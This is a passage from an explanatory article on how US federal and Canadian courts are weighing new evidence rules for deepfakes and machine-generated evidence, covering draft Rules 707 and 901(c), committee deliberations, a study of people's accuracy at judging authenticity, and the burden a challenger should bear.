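Opponents of Rule 707 told the committee that the rule's note would make reliability too hard to prove. They objected to its suggestion that parties validate a tool in circumstances similar to those of the case, and they expected litigants to use the rule to demand access to proprietary software. A party that hires an expert in advance doesn't need Rule 707, they said, but one that doesn't may face a challenge after the deadline for naming experts has passed, and very few litigants can afford a backup expert.

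Young and colleagues recommend secrecy to protect detectors against attackers, but in court the other side must be able to question how a detector works and where it fails. The detectors that resist attack best may therefore be the hardest to use at trial.

### Why there is still no rule

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and the professor Maura Grossman first proposed Rule 901(c). Under their version, a challenger had to show that electronic evidence was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The other side could still use the evidence by showing that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. The two tests fit together oddly, because a judge who already thinks a recording is probably fake will see little value in it as proof. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra also disliked the proposal.

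Losey's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024) reports that on 19 April 2024 the committee considered whether AI evidence needed new rules and answered "not yet". That November it agreed to draft two, one on deepfakes and one on machine-generated evidence. In May 2025 it chose not to publish the deepfake draft but kept it on the agenda. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a rule it could adopt quickly if problems arose. Meanwhile, the draft on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, went out for public comment.

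Holding a draft in reserve saves less time than it may seem. A federal evidence rule has to go through public comment, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can stop it. Capra calculated that the draft couldn't take effect before December 2028 even if the committee approved it for comment in spring 2026. He suggested publishing it anyway and withdrawing it after a year if few deepfakes had reached the courts. The committee decided against that in May 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends no action on Rule 707 for now and says the committee will study both subjects further at its next meeting. According to Brinsa, Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, said a year's delay was reasonable if it meant getting the rule right. The delay would push the earliest date to December 2029.

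The next meeting, in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said AI images keep improving and doubted that any scientific method would detect them in future. She said there is no universal way to verify content because each company has its own watermarking system, and that these systems will improve without becoming completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people can't distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material, and that fakes now take little time or money to make.

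Both panelists have worked on content credentials, so they have a professional interest in that alternative to detection. But they know the technology well, and their admission doesn't flatter their employers. Brinsa treats their admission as a prediction, not a proof. For now, a flag from the best tools is still useful evidence, though a clearance is weak evidence. If Anderson is right, both sides in a dispute like the one over the shop video would have to rely on witnesses, other footage and the file's history.

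The panel also included people who examine recordings professionally or defend people accused on the basis of them: Hany Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of the federal standards agency NIST, an expert witness in digital forensics and a litigation specialist from the federal defenders. The press mostly covered the industry's warning, as in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

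The committee might not act. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, slow rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### Would judges do better than juries?

Under the draft, judges would decide more of the authenticity question that Rule 901 now leaves to jurors. Capra thinks judges will be better at this, partly because they will see such disputes repeatedly. Delfino wanted judges to decide authenticity entirely. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed this "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*).

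*The Authentication Illusion*, by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier (forthcoming in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*), tests the federal rules' unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can do so well enough for the process to work (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). In the study, 1,783 people judged whether 28 items of evidence were genuine or synthetic. Their accuracy was slightly below chance, and people with legal training did no better than the rest.

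This weakens the case for moving the decision to judges if judges only watch the video. Experience may not help them much either, since they rarely find out afterwards whether an exhibit was fake, and very few of the federal judges surveyed had ever faced a deepfake challenge. But a judge at a pretrial hearing, unlike a juror, can order a party to produce the original file or question the person who recorded it. The National Center for State Courts already gives judges a list of questions about where an exhibit came from, who had access to it, whether anyone changed it and what corroborates it.

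Wang and colleagues sensibly propose a hybrid system rather than human judgement alone, but a system that relied on detectors would bring back the problem of validating them.

The result is also a problem for genuine recordings under the present rule. If jurors can't tell real recordings from fake ones, looking carefully at the shop video won't show them that it is real. They will have to rely on whether they believe the passer-by and how much doubt the shop's lawyer has raised.

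### How much should a challenger have to show?

Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues for leaving the rules alone because he expects jurors to adjust as fakes become common, relying less on the recording itself and more on the witness who presents it. Capra replied that jurors would be fooled during a long transition, and that Cheng's approach would let lawyers routinely argue that no recording can be believed. Cheng's approach would also hurt people who have genuine recordings but no credible witness, such as a victim who was asleep or the heirs of someone who filmed an attack and died in it.

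Audrey Mitchell, writing as a law student, thinks existing powers can stop baseless claims for now, though she expects the rules to need systemic change eventually. Professional ethics rules forbid lawyers from raising issues without a basis in fact, and judges can issue standing orders that require a pretrial hearing on any deepfake allegation. But the ethics rules don't bind people who represent themselves, as many litigants in family disputes do. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, also asked the October meeting to consider whether either draft is necessary.

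If the committee adopts Rule 901(c), its effect will depend largely on how judges read "sufficient to support a finding". Suppose one detector's flag is enough, and 200 of 1,000 contested recordings are fake. A challenger could run a recording through ten detectors online in a few minutes. If every challenger did this, and the detectors were independent and each erred 5% of the time, about 320 of the 800 genuine recordings would face the higher standard, along with the 200 fakes. The people offering those 320 recordings would each have to find more proof or drop the recording.

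A demanding threshold can also harm people targeted by fake recordings. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, has described how easily someone could clone a spouse's voice, make a threatening message and use it to get a restraining order. A person accused with a fake may have good reasons for doubt but no money for an expert. If judges required an expert's report, and only a quarter of the people facing fakes could pay for one, the stricter test would not be applied to 150 of the 200 fakes.

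A reasonable middle course would require whoever disputes a recording to give a specific reason to doubt it, but not to hire an expert. The spouse could point to phone records that show no such call. The shop could point to a customer record that contradicts the date, but it couldn't rely on one tool's flag without disclosing every tool it tried. Judges would have to give less weight to any of Capra's grounds for doubt that ordinary forwarding also produces. If real doubt remains and one side can't pay for an expert, federal judges can appoint one under Rule 706 and, in civil cases, decide how the parties share the cost. That helps only when the recording matters enough to justify the expense.

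The rule would also apply to the alibi video that Judge Singas imagined. Prosecutors could no longer dismiss it just by calling it a deepfake, but if they produced enough evidence of fabrication, the defendant would have to persuade the judge that it was probably authentic.

Brinsa raises a different objection, that when a file can't be authenticated on its own, whoever holds the records of its history has the advantage. In the shop case, the shop probably has its own security footage, system logs and an employee who can explain them, while the customer has a copy of a copy. The shop could authenticate its recordings more easily and could attack the customer's video for lacking records that the shop keeps routinely. Stricter proof of origin would favour companies and police departments in many disputes with individuals, whichever side was telling the truth.

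Courts can reduce this advantage in a way that the public can't, because a judge can order the shop to hand over its footage and penalise it for destroying any. If the shop's camera recorded the same blow from another angle, the customer no longer needs to show much of the video's history. The passer-by's phone would have helped too, so a lawyer who receives footage like this should ask for the device before it is lost or replaced.

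### Canada's approach

The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance that applies existing principles and creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges shouldn't accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it, but should decide from the rest of the evidence. The guidance cites an Ontario ruling in which a court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't specify how much evidence a challenger must offer.

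Ontario is going further for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected that month. For someone with a genuine phone video, the most important detail will be whether the other side has to produce any evidence of fakery before she must pay to prove the video is real.
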